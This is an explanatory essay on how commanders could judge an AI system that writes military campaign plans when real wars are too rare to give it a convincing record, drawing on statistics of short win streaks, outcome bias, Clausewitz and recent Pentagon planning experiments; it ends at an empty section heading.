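# Establishing the track record of an AI strategist when wars are rare

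## What an AI strategist would have to prove

Military planning means deciding which forces go where, in what order and for what purpose. Staffs of officers do this, often over many months, and software has begun to help them. An *AI strategist* is an AI system that would take over more of the job by writing or choosing the plans for whole campaigns or wars, rather than aiming a weapon or sorting intelligence.

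Commanders normally check a plan by following its reasoning. A capable enough AI strategist may produce an *opaque plan*, one whose reasoning they cannot follow well enough to check. They would then have to judge it mostly by how the system's earlier plans turned out. War is a poor source of such evidence because big wars are decades apart, they differ in weapons, geography and politics, and everyone who might fight in the next war studies the previous one.

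### Campaigns, plans and courses of action

Military officers distinguish three levels of decision, and the Allied invasion of France in 1944 shows all of them. At the strategic level, governments had agreed to defeat Germany before Japan, and to land an army in north-west Europe to do so. At the operational level, planners chose Normandy over the shorter crossing to Calais, and decided that the troops would get ashore, join up the beachheads, take the port of Cherbourg, build up supplies and then break out. At the tactical level, an officer under fire on Omaha Beach had to choose which gully to attack.

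An AI strategist works at the operational and strategic levels of war, where there is the least evidence about which decisions were good. An army makes thousands of tactical decisions in a week of fighting and learns within hours how most of them went. An operational plan takes months to succeed or fail. A strategic choice may be tested only once in a generation, and historians will still disagree about the result.

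A *campaign* is a series of linked military operations that serve one strategic aim. The plan for it states that aim, what the planners believe about the enemy, the phases of the fighting, the forces for each phase, the flow of fuel and ammunition, and who commands whom. It also has branches (what to do if the enemy acts differently than expected) and sequels (what to do after a phase ends, well or badly). The staff first drafts several *courses of action*, which are alternative ways of carrying out the mission. Each sets out who does what, where, when and why, so that the commander can compare them. The commander picks one, and the staff develops it into the full plan. Planning for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, according to *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper by Scale AI, which sells the Pentagon software to shorten the process.

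Staffs have several ways to test a course of action without fighting. In a *wargame*, players make decisions against an opponent, and no real forces move. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes a game that ended in March 2026 and occupied more than 150 people for two weeks, so repeating such games thousands of times is impractical. A *simulation* is a computer model that calculates what happens when specified forces with specified orders meet. Staffs can run it many times, but every result depends on what its builders assumed about missiles, morale and the weather. An *exercise* puts real forces in the field, where trucks break down and radios fail, but stops short of combat.

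Wargames and exercises both need *adjudication*, deciding what each move achieves, such as whether the bombers got through. Simulations need *validation*, a check of how well the model matches the part of the world it will be used for, and often *accreditation*, an official decision that the model is good enough for one stated use. In practice, people use "wargame" and "simulation" loosely. Software that performs "automated wargaming" may include an opponent that chooses its moves to win, or it may be a simulation with the enemy's orders fixed in advance. Anyone judging a record has to find out which, because beating a scripted enemy is much weaker evidence for a plan than beating one that is trying to win.

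### What planning software does in late 2026

Thunderforge is the best-known American project. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. Anduril supplied its Lattice software and Microsoft supplied a large language model. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted a system that digests large volumes of planning information, drafts operations plans and orders, automatically wargames courses of action, and compares their advantages and risks. Thunderforge's first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and its intended uses included campaign development.

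Thunderforge reaches the level of decision that matters here, though as an assistant. An IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes AI agents that act as digital staff officers, criticising war plans and flagging weaknesses the human planners missed. The US Army's COA-GPT, a smaller system of a similar kind, generates and compares courses of action. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the system will cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

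Results across the services are uneven. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, quotes an Army intelligence adviser, Paul Damchik, who credits AI with success in recognising targets but says that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". *Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a targeting process in which 20 people with AI software did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But it finds that the main obstacle to repeating this in ammunition supply and air planning is getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

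On a sponsored page for Thunderforge, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. The underlying result covers only *mission analysis*. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), an unnamed defence research organisation found that planning teams finished this step 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis comes early, before any course of action exists, when staff work out what their orders require, what resources they have and what limits they face. If it takes up a fifth of the planning effort, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by about 7%.

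AI tools may do best at mission analysis. In War on the Rocks, a teacher and a graduate of a military planning course found that students used their AI tool far more in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less as planning went on.

A staff that finishes early can examine more options. But a staff can also describe its problem quickly and accurately and then write a plan that loses, and the 36% figure does not measure whether the plan would win. *Agentic Warfare*, a short policy paper by Scale AI, concedes that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve the speed of planning or the quality of courses of action. It asks the Pentagon to order comparisons between staffs with and without AI in every major wargame that uses AI.

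### Why the record has to stand in for the reasoning

Thunderforge's programme lead, Bryce Goodman, has warned that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. Any officer with a map would catch that error. A plan is harder to check if it depends on the enemy moving its reserves north on day 12 because of something that happened to its fuel depots on day 3. If the AI strategist reached that expectation by comparing many thousands of simulated wars, officers could not confirm it with a map, and no staff could read the comparisons in the time available.

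Asking the system to explain itself is of limited help, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the system arrived at the plan. In a separate report on AI for military decisions, CSET cautions that language models can invent justifications and can make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

Chess grandmasters take seriously engine moves they cannot explain, because engines have beaten the best human players over a huge number of games. Trusting that record is reasonable because it is so long and the next game will have the same rules. An AI's war plan would have no comparable record behind it, because wars are rare and the next one may be fought under different conditions.

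Even when nobody can follow a whole plan, the staff can check parts of it, such as whether the ships have enough fuel and whether the bridges will carry the tanks. These checks rule out foolish plans. For what they can't check, mainly what the enemy will do and whether the whole plan will work, they have to rely on the strategist's track record.

Vendors are already moving toward offering track records in place of arguments, perhaps unintentionally. In *The Agentic Coalition*, Scale AI describes agents that run thousands of simulated variations and present planners with "optimal, pre-validated" courses of action. The same paper insists that machine processes stay traceable and that commanders keep the decision. Yet a commander who receives an option labeled "validated" is given a track record instead of the reasons for choosing it. Because that record comes entirely from simulation, it is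 only as reliable as the validation of the simulator.

### Three claims inside "it works"

Someone who says that an AI strategist works may mean that it beats the *baseline* on average, where the baseline is whatever the commander would otherwise use, usually a human staff. This is the easiest claim to test. Evaluators can give both the same problems, run their plans against the same opposition, and score the results, using enough different problems to average out luck.

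A commander will care about avoiding catastrophic failures at least as much as about average performance, and a good average can hide such failures. Suppose judges score campaigns from 0 to 100 and the human staff gets 60 every time. The AI strategist gets 70 in nineteen campaigns out of twenty and 0 in the other. Its average is 66.5, which beats the staff's, but if 0 means a lost army or a nuclear exchange, few governments would accept the risk. A short run of successes wouldn't rule out this flaw, because a system that has it would more likely than not get through ten campaigns without failing. Evidence about rare disasters requires either a very large number of trials or testers who deliberately try to make the system fail, using deception, missing data and situations chosen to confuse it.

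Another reason to treat disasters separately from averages is that copies of one AI strategist would share any flaw it has. With human generals, one commander's blunder in Europe does not make another's blunder in the Pacific much more likely.

The last claim is that past performance carries over to the next war, and more trials of the same kind don't support it. A system might win ten thousand simulated battles, and lose none badly, because it has learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator. CSET gives several reasons for doubt. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and data about combat is scarce. Physical laws allow good predictions of where a shell will land, but there are no accurate models of human interactions. Some uncertainty about what the enemy will do remains, however good the system is. Supporting the claim would require evidence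 that the test opponents think and adapt as the real one would, that the simulator has matched real fighting, and that the system keeps its advantage when the weapons or the terrain change.

Each claim can hold while another fails. A cautious system might never lose an army and still do worse than the staff on average. A system that is better and safer in every test may have learned to fight an enemy that no longer exists. The claim that test performance will carry over to a real war looks the hardest of the three to establish, because only the war itself can provide decisive evidence.

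### Writing a claim that a trial could refute

"The system produces superior plans" cannot fail a test, because it leaves open superior at what, against whom, and compared with whose. A usable claim names the mission, the opponent, the baseline, the measure of success and the loss its users will tolerate. An invented example:

> The mission is to defend an island against a landing by the attacker's forces as of 2027, under a human team free to choose its own plan. In wargames, the defender holds the main port at day 30 at least ten percentage points more often with the AI strategist's plans than with plans from the command's own staff, which has the same intelligence and its usual four days. With the AI's plans, the defender loses over half its fleet in no more than one game in a hundred.

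Each part of the claim closes a loophole. Without a named opponent, a vendor can choose a weak one. Tired students with half the intelligence are easy to beat, so the claim specifies what the human staff gets. The measure is something an umpire can check on the board on a fixed day. The AI strategist may sacrifice anything the claim does not count, including the whole fleet to keep the port, so the claim limits losses. A government would probably also want a limit on escalation, since a strike on the attacker's homeland might also save the port.

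Someone other than the vendor should set these numbers before the first game. Choosing the measure afterwards makes it far too easy to find one on which the system did well.

The example covers the strategist's average performance and, in its last sentence, the disasters. It doesn't address whether the results would carry over to a real war. The words "in wargames" and "as of 2027" limit the claim to what the evidence would support.

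Existing trials provide part of the evidence needed. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), asked whether AI could produce mission analysis comparable in quality to a human staff's. It had a baseline (the human staff's work) and a measure (the quality of the analysis) but no opponent, which mission analysis does not require. The U.S. Air Force rated options for action and found 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of the humans', but the rating did not test them against an enemy. Scale AI proposes comparing planning speed, quality of courses of action, identification of risks and staff performance under pressure. Judges could score all four without learning whether the plan would win.

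A staff officer might object that no human would pass such a test either, and would be largely right. Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Normandy invasion, had never led troops in battle before 1942. Most generals enter their first war with a long career, some schooling, and experience of exercises such as Pacific Sentry, which helps the Indo-Pacific command's components get certified as ready for combat (Defense One, 2025). Demanding certainty from an AI strategist would hold it to a standard that no commander has met. The fair comparison is with the human staff that would otherwise write the plan, though that staff, unlike the author of an opaque plan, can answer questions about it.

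## What a handful of real campaigns can prove

Armies judge human commanders by short records too. During the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were "great". Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that the opposing forces in most theatres were roughly equal, which makes each battle something like a coin toss. At those odds, half of all generals would win their first battle, a quarter would win their first two, and one in 32, or about three in a hundred, would win all five. The historian John Keegan told the story in *The Face of Battle*, and Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* repeats it as a warning to managers who appraise their staff.

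Skill in generalship could be real and fairly common despite Fermi's reply. Imagine 1,000 generals, of whom 100 are good enough to win 70% of their battles while the other 900 win half. About 17 of the good ones will win five in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), and so will about 28 of the others. Groves would count 45 great generals in a thousand, which is hard to tell from a rough "three in a hundred". A government that hired one of the 45 would still probably get an ordinary general who had been lucky. A government considering an AI strategist with five victories is in much the same position.

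### The pilot with eighty victories

In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tested Fermi's idea on the 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. Pilots suit the question better than generals because the successful ones fought dozens of times and a defeat usually ended the record. The most successful, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80 credited victories when he was shot down and killed in 1918. If each fight were a coin toss, the chance of winning 80 in a row would be about one in a trillion trillion, which at first sight rules out luck.

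But German pilots had better than even odds of winning a fight. Their air force credited them with 6,759 victories, and they suffered 810 defeats, counting a defeat as a pilot's death or capture. On average, they therefore lost 10.7% of recorded fights. At that rate, a given pilot had about one chance in 8,500 of winning 80 fights in a row, and there was a 29% chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would do so.

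This first calculation treats all pilots as equally good, but the data contradict that. Pilots lost 25% of first fights, 14% of second fights, 7% of fifth fights, and about 3% from around the tenth onwards. Simkin and Roychowdhury attributed the fall to weak pilots dying early and leaving the strong ones. They assumed each pilot had a fixed defeat rate, found the spread of rates across the force that best fit the records, and used it to estimate each pilot's skill. Richthofen lost one of his 81 fights, a rate of 1.2%, but they estimated his underlying rate at 2.5%, because a pilot with such a record is more likely to be good and lucky than uniquely good with average luck. About 27% of the pilots had a defeat rate of 2.5% or lower, so Richthofen was well above average, but hundreds of others were probably as good.

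The calculation leaves out learning. Survivors may have lost less often because they had become better pilots, and Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that their data cannot separate the two explanations. They argue that allowing for learning would make Richthofen's inborn talent look even less special. They are right about inborn talent, but an air force choosing a squadron leader cares about present skill, whether inborn or learned. Benjamin and Tifrea's *Learning by Dying* (2007) attributes to learning a 98% fall in the combat death rate of British navy captains between 1660 and 1815, a period in which the navy also won far more often. An AI strategist that nobody updates between campaigns learns nothing from them. If its developer does update it, the early victories belong partly to a different system.

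Two German pilots also sometimes claimed the same aircraft, and military historians found cases where the credit went to the one with the higher rank or score. A pilot's reputation could therefore raise the score that was supposed to justify it. A headquarters that believes in its AI strategist could easily inflate the strategist's record in the same way, by crediting the plan when a campaign succeeds and blaming its execution when it fails.

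### What one commander changes

A general's results also depend on the troops, the supplies and the enemy, so isolating the general's contribution requires estimating what someone else would have achieved with the same army. Few researchers have tried this, and Wagstaff (2019) notes in *Organizing evaluation* that research on military effectiveness has largely ignored the quality of leadership.

One shortcut is to infer a commander's skill from the result of a battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) attributes Robert E. Lee's victory over Hooker's larger army at Chancellorsville, in the American Civil War, to Lee being "a 10 to Hooker's 5". It assumes that the troops on both sides were equally good, so it credits generalship for any victory that numbers can't explain. Ratings derived this way can't explain the battles they came from, and whether they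 would predict the next one is an open question. The result itself can also be disputed. The essay counts Antietam as a win for Lee but notes that others give it to the Union.

Approaches that rely more on statistics also fail when records are thin. *The 10 best generals of all time, determined by statistical analysis* (Stilwell, 2021) describes a popular ranking that covers 3,580 battles but 6,619 generals. Assuming one general on each side, that averages barely more than one battle per general.

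The best evidence on commanders and battle results comes from naval warfare. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) assembled the careers of 5,848 British naval officers and the histories of 3,904 ships between 1690 and 1849 to test whether officers promoted through family ties to the heads of the navy fought better or worse than the rest. They compared the same officers before and after promotion, and officers holding similar positions in the line of battle. They also coded 172 duels between single ships. Because these ships met by chance, well-connected officers could not have arranged weak opponents. Those officers won markedly more of the duels, mainly because fewer of their fights were inconclusive.

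So commanders do make a difference that researchers can detect after accounting for ships and assignments. But Voth and Xu drew on 529 actions (94 by fleets, 263 by smaller groups and the 172 duels), and they detected a difference between two large groups of officers. An AI strategist's employer would face the harder problem of judging one particular commander, which Voth and Xu did not have to do.

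Researchers have rated individual commanders where the data are much denser. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) used records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War to rate captains, who each led about 100 men, by how few of their men deserted in quiet weeks. In 19 major battles, desertions rose by 4.3% under the weaker half of captains and by 2.5% under the better half over the day of battle and the next two days. When a captain died in one battle and a better one replaced him, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7%, which suggests that the captains themselves caused the difference.

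However, desertion is not the same as defeat, and captains don't set strategy. An earlier version of the work, *What makes Effective Leaders?* (Dippel and Ferrara, 2023), found that captains affected cohesion more than any other rank did. Van Dam (2026), in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*, puts their influence at over three times that of any general, and infers that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than the reverse. The desertion figures can't support that inference, because a general's main job is deciding where and when to fight. They do show how much of a campaign is outside the planner's control. An AI strategist would replace the general's work, but the result would still depend on hundreds of captains.

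### Bounds, power and the supply of wars

Suppose an AI strategist has planned five campaigns and won them all. If its true win rate is *p*, the chance of five wins is *p*⁵. Setting *p*⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.55, the lowest win rate that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a 95% lower confidence bound. By the usual standard, the record rules out any win rate below 55%, but the strategist could still be anywhere from slightly better than a coin flip to perfect.

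A planner of trials would start from the other end and ask how many campaigns it takes to recognise a good system. The standard calculation fixes two risks: a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is the trial's *power*. For a system with true win rate *p*₁ against a known benchmark *p*₀, the number of campaigns is approximately

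*n* = [ (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

The square roots measure how much luck scatters the results, 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two risks, and the denominator is the advantage to be detected. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from a 50% one takes 47 campaigns. A strategist who tossed a coin would win 23 or 24 of those on average, and would win 31 or more only about 2% of the time. A strategist with a 70% win rate would win at least 31 nearly 80% of the time.

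Smaller advantages take far more campaigns to detect. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes 783, because the advantage is a quarter as large and the scatter in the observed win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of campaigns. Both figures also assume that evaluators already know the baseline would win exactly half. If they have to measure the human staff's win rate as well, telling 70% from 50% takes about 93 campaigns for the AI and another 93 for the staff.

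Disasters need a separate calculation because we hope to see none. If a system has a disaster in a fraction *f* of campaigns, the chance of getting through *n* campaigns without one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper bound on *f* of roughly 3/*n*, once *n* is more than a few dozen. A hundred campaigns without a disaster are therefore consistent with a disaster rate of up to about 3%, and it takes 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. The approximation is poor for five such campaigns, where the exact bound is 45%.

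A short record is much better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one. If the disaster rate really were 1%, the chance of even one disaster in five campaigns would be just under 5%. Losing a single army early on should therefore greatly reduce confidence in the claim, while five successes should raise it only slightly.

Too few wars occur to reach these numbers. The usual source for counting them is the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* (2010), whose list of wars between states is still at version 4.0 and ends in 2007. It contains 95 wars, or about one every two years, and later ones such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine bring the total to roughly a hundred. The table unrealistically assumes that one AI strategist plans a single campaign in every such war, and that wars continue at the same rate.

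| What the record has to show | Independent campaigns needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| A win rate of 70% and not 50% | 47 | 95 |
| A disaster rate below 5%, with no disasters seen | 59 | 120 |
| A disaster rate below 1%, with no disasters seen | 299 | 600 |
| A win rate of 55% and not 50% | 783 | 1,600 |

The records of past wars also contain errors. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, re-examined the 95 wars and concluded that over 30% need a correction to at least one basic fact: whether the war took place, who fought in it, who started it or how it ended. Errors about outcomes would raise the number of campaigns needed above. If historians recorded one result in ten the wrong way round, a strategist that truly wins 70% of campaigns would appear to win 66%, and distinguishing it from a coin flip would take 75 campaigns instead of 47.

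### Updating a belief

People have some opinion of an AI strategist before they see its results, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine that opinion with the results. Suppose the system wins either 70% or 50% of its campaigns. Each win is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the rate is 70% as if it is 50%, so five wins multiply the odds in favor of 70% by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

The probability that the system is the good kind after five wins depends on the odds at the start. A commander who gave it a 10% chance began with odds of 1 to 9. Five wins multiply these by 5.4, giving odds of 5.4 to 9, or a probability of 37%. This is the same case as the thousand generals, where 17 of the 45 winners were good. A commander who started at 50% would reach 84% on the same evidence, so two reasonable people can disagree about whether to trust the system.

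A loss shifts the odds more than a win does here. It multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so if the system loses the sixth campaign, the sceptical commander's confidence drops from 37% to 26%. The system would have to win 16 campaigns in a row to raise that confidence from its initial 10% to 95%. A fuller analysis would spread the initial belief over every possible win rate, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did for their pilots, but a short record would remain weak evidence.

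### When five wins count for less than five

These calculations all assume a single system, unrelated campaigns and evenly matched sides. Real records will probably violate each assumption, usually in ways that make the system look better than it is.

Suppose a defence ministry is choosing among 20 AI systems, each with a 50% chance of winning any campaign it plans. If each plans five campaigns, the chance that at least one system wins all five is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%, and the ministry could mistake that system's luck for skill. To keep the risk of such a mistake under 5%, it would have to require nine straight wins. Versions count as candidates too, so a vendor that tries 20 configurations and presents only the best creates the same problem, even though the ministry sees a single product. The simplest remedy is to disregard the wins that led to the choice and test the chosen system on new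 campaigns, which is easy in a simulator but close to impossible in war.

The Bayesian figure of 37% still holds after this kind of selection, provided that one in ten of the original candidates was good. A buyer who sees only the winner will find that hard to check.

Campaigns also come in clusters. Someone short of wars might count each campaign within them, or each pair of opponents. The Correlates of War Project itself publishes a second list that splits multi-country wars into pairs of states. But campaigns in the same war share an enemy, a set of weapons and often a common reason for success, such as the other side running out of fuel. Survey statisticians handle this with the *design effect*. If the record has *m* campaigns from each war, and the results within a war have correlation *r*, then

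effective sample size = number of campaigns / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent campaigns that would provide as much evidence as the record does. With *r* = 0 every campaign counts in full, and with *r* = 1 each war counts once, however many campaigns it contained. If a record has 20 campaigns, five from each of four wars, and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 campaigns count as fewer than seven. If all the campaigns come from one war, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.2, even 50 victorious campaigns in one war count as fewer than five independent results. No one has a good estimate of *r* for an AI strategist, so an evaluator should probably try several values before believing any total.

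How much a win proves also depends on the opposition. Fermi assumed equal forces, but governments try to start wars they expect to win. If an ordinary staff had an 80% chance of winning each campaign, it would win five in a row about one time in three. Someone who began with a 10% belief that the AI strategist wins 90% of the time should then raise it to only 17% after five straight wins. The German pilots also built some of their record against weaker opponents, since they flew fighters and often faced less well armed aircraft.

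Adjusting for the strength of the enemy is hard. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, and that leadership, morale and surprise also contributed. An analysis published by the Dupuy Institute looked at how often the smaller force won in two collections of engagements, and concluded that force ratios predicted success poorly in both. Both findings can be true, because numbers may help on average and still leave most single battles hard to predict, particularly since a commander with fewer troops tends to attack only when something else is in their favour. An evaluator who corrects an AI strategist's record for force ratios alone will still credit it with some advantages that it did not create.

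### Prior evidence and finer measures

Governments still manage to appoint some good generals, because they know more about a candidate than the number of battles won. Voth and Xu argue that the well-connected officers succeeded because the admirals in charge of promotion had better information about relatives than about strangers, and most used it to promote the able ones. Strong evidence from outside real campaigns can likewise help in judging an AI strategist. If wargames and other trials had justified 80% confidence in the strategist before its first real campaign, five wins would raise that to 96%.

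The people who hold this private knowledge may be biased. In the same navy, when the admirals leaned towards favouritism, the connected officers they promoted did worse. An AI strategist's developer knows the system best but also has the strongest reason to recommend it. The Union Army had the opposite problem, a lack of such private knowledge. According to Van Dam, its best captains rose no faster than its worst, and companies that elected their captains would have done as well choosing them at random.

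Recording the margin of victory also helps, because a crushing win is better evidence of skill than a narrow one. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve, and a strategist that wins 70% of its campaigns has an average margin about half a standard deviation above zero. An evaluator who measures the margin can then tell this strategist from a coin-tosser in 29 campaigns instead of 47. For a strategist that wins 55%, the number drops from 783 to 498. Both tests would still take more campaigns than a real military career includes. Judging the decisions themselves, to remove luck from the results, might reduce the number further.

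Finer scores worked only partly in tests of RAID, a planning aid that predicted enemy moves and recommended friendly ones. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes games in which human commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations. Judges scored them on progress towards the objective, enemies killed, and avoiding friendly and civilian losses. The commanders did better with RAID, but the statistical significance was only 81%, which usually means that luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The scores also depended on weights that the designers tuned for each type of mission and experts reviewed. Weighing friendly casualties differently against an hour's progress could have changed the scores.

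The choice of measure matters even more in a real war. The historian Cathal Nolan argues in War on the Rocks that superior generals can win a battle or a campaign but do not deliver strategic victory in long wars between major powers. If Nolan is right, an AI strategist could score very well on ground taken and losses avoided in a war that its government was on course to lose.

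## Judging the decision rather than the result

A plan's success depends partly on events the planners can't control, so a bad plan can succeed where a good one fails. Suppose one plan would succeed in 70% of wars like the coming one and another in 40%, and two armies each try one in separate wars. The better plan wins while the worse one loses only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). The reverse happens 12% of the time. In the remaining 46%, both plans win or both lose, so the results don't show which was better.

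An evaluator who could score the plans directly would not have to wait dozens of campaigns for luck to average out. But people find it hard to judge a decision once they know how it turned out.

### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) measured outcome bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). One physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died, though the two descriptions were otherwise identical. When the experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.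 *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

A reader might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

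The last experiment comes closest to hiring a strategist. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who chose which deck of cards to draw from for both of them, and a red card paid each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version the partner drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the unknown deck was rich in red, but correct after a black one. Yet the students preferred the lucky partner to the one who had reasoned better. When the partner switched by mistake and won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. When the partner switched correctly and lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

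Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, especially with little else to go on. A commander who can't read an AI strategist's reasons for a plan is in roughly that position. Those reasons may have been good, and a single result is only weak evidence about them.

### Clausewitz on judging commanders

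The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz took up the same problem in Book II, chapter 5 of *On War*. He wrote that a critic who praises or blames a general should collect everything the general knew and all his motives, and leave out whatever the general could not have known, above all the result. Clausewitz thought no critic could fully do this. Some of what the general knew is lost, and his motives survive mainly in memoirs, which may misrepresent them. And a critic who has learned where the enemy's reserves were can't reconstruct how likely each guess about them seemed at the time.

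Both problems are smaller with an AI strategist. Its operators can save every report it received and the time each one arrived, so later judges can see exactly what information it had. Judges who score the plan before anyone executes it cannot be influenced by the result. However, the system's reasons for choosing the plan may still be as hard to determine as those of a general who has died.

Clausewitz also held that a critic may not condemn a choice without naming a better one, and looking for alternatives led him to fault a famous success. In July 1796 Napoleon abandoned his siege of Mantua, in northern Italy, to attack the Austrian columns marching to relieve it. He beat them, and critics only admired the decision. But he had to give up his siege guns, and the city, which had been about to fall, held out for six months. Clausewitz argued that Napoleon's 40,000 men could have stayed behind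 fortified lines around Mantua, where they would have had little to fear from 50,000 Austrians. Critics had missed this option partly because such lines had gone out of fashion. Evaluators who investigate only an AI strategist's defeats would miss errors of this kind.

Clausewitz accepted judging a decision by its result when it depended on something no critic could have worked out beforehand. Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 was such a case, because it depended on whether the Tsar would make peace once Moscow fell. Similar gambles had worked in 1805, 1807 and 1809, and Clausewitz was content to say that Napoleon had judged his opponents correctly on those occasions and wrongly in 1812. An enemy government's reaction is also the part of an AI's plan that a staff is least able to check. Clausewitz's advice would be to reason as far as possible and rely on results for the rest, but an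 AI strategist will have few results to judge because wars are rare.

### Blind rating by experts

The most direct way to score a plan is to have experts rate it using the information its author had, without knowing who wrote it or how it turned out. A panel can rate dozens of plans in a week without waiting for a war.

The US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, the source of the 97% and 48% figures quoted earlier, is the best-known comparison of this general kind. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem as tools from six companies in the autumn of 2025. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, while others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled,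 drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action and the AI systems took less than one.

A gap between 97% and 48% is too wide to blame on luck unless the sample was tiny. With the same error risks as in the campaign calculations, about a dozen independent options from each side would be enough to detect it. The harder question is what caused the gap, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the effort, gave Breaking Defense several possible reasons:

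- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most knew air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare.
- The participants normally work on classified networks with real performance data. The experiment used unclassified approximations, so that civilian companies could take part.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material. People under deliberate time pressure forgot parts of it, and the software did not.
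- The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could digest them.

The 97% score therefore reflects both the tool and its engineers' preparation, which a headquarters might not have time to repeat in a war. It is also the best tool's score, while 48% is the figure for the human participants as a group. The best human team might have done much better than 48%, just as the luckiest of 20 AI systems looks better than a typical one. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who rated the options or whether the raters knew which ones came from a machine.

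Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The Air Force's previous experiment, DASH-2, shows the kind of error a rater has to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. Not all of the algorithm's options were viable. Claude's example was a weapon with an infrared sensor matched to a target under cloud, an error that a rater would notice only by comparing the sensor with the weather report. DASH-3 may not have tested whether the tools had stopped making this mistake, because its simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added it by hand as events such as airfield closures.

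The volume of solutions can also make an AI strategist hard to judge. In DASH-2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Nobody can carefully rate 6,000 solutions, and they would not be 6,000 independent pieces of evidence. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, so one fault was making at least a fifth of them invalid. The effective sample size is probably closer to the number of problems than to the number of solutions.

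Raters also need a standard, and a staff-college experiment on mission analysis used similarity to human work. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents. The staff took about five hours and the pair took two. The pair's briefing scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the AI could not draw. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the staff's work, so the pair could not earn credit for improving on it, even though Weist and Kepley judged the AI's mission statement clearer than the staff's. The same scale would penalise an AI strategist for every departure from what the staff would have done, even when the departure was an improvement.

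### Subtracting the luck

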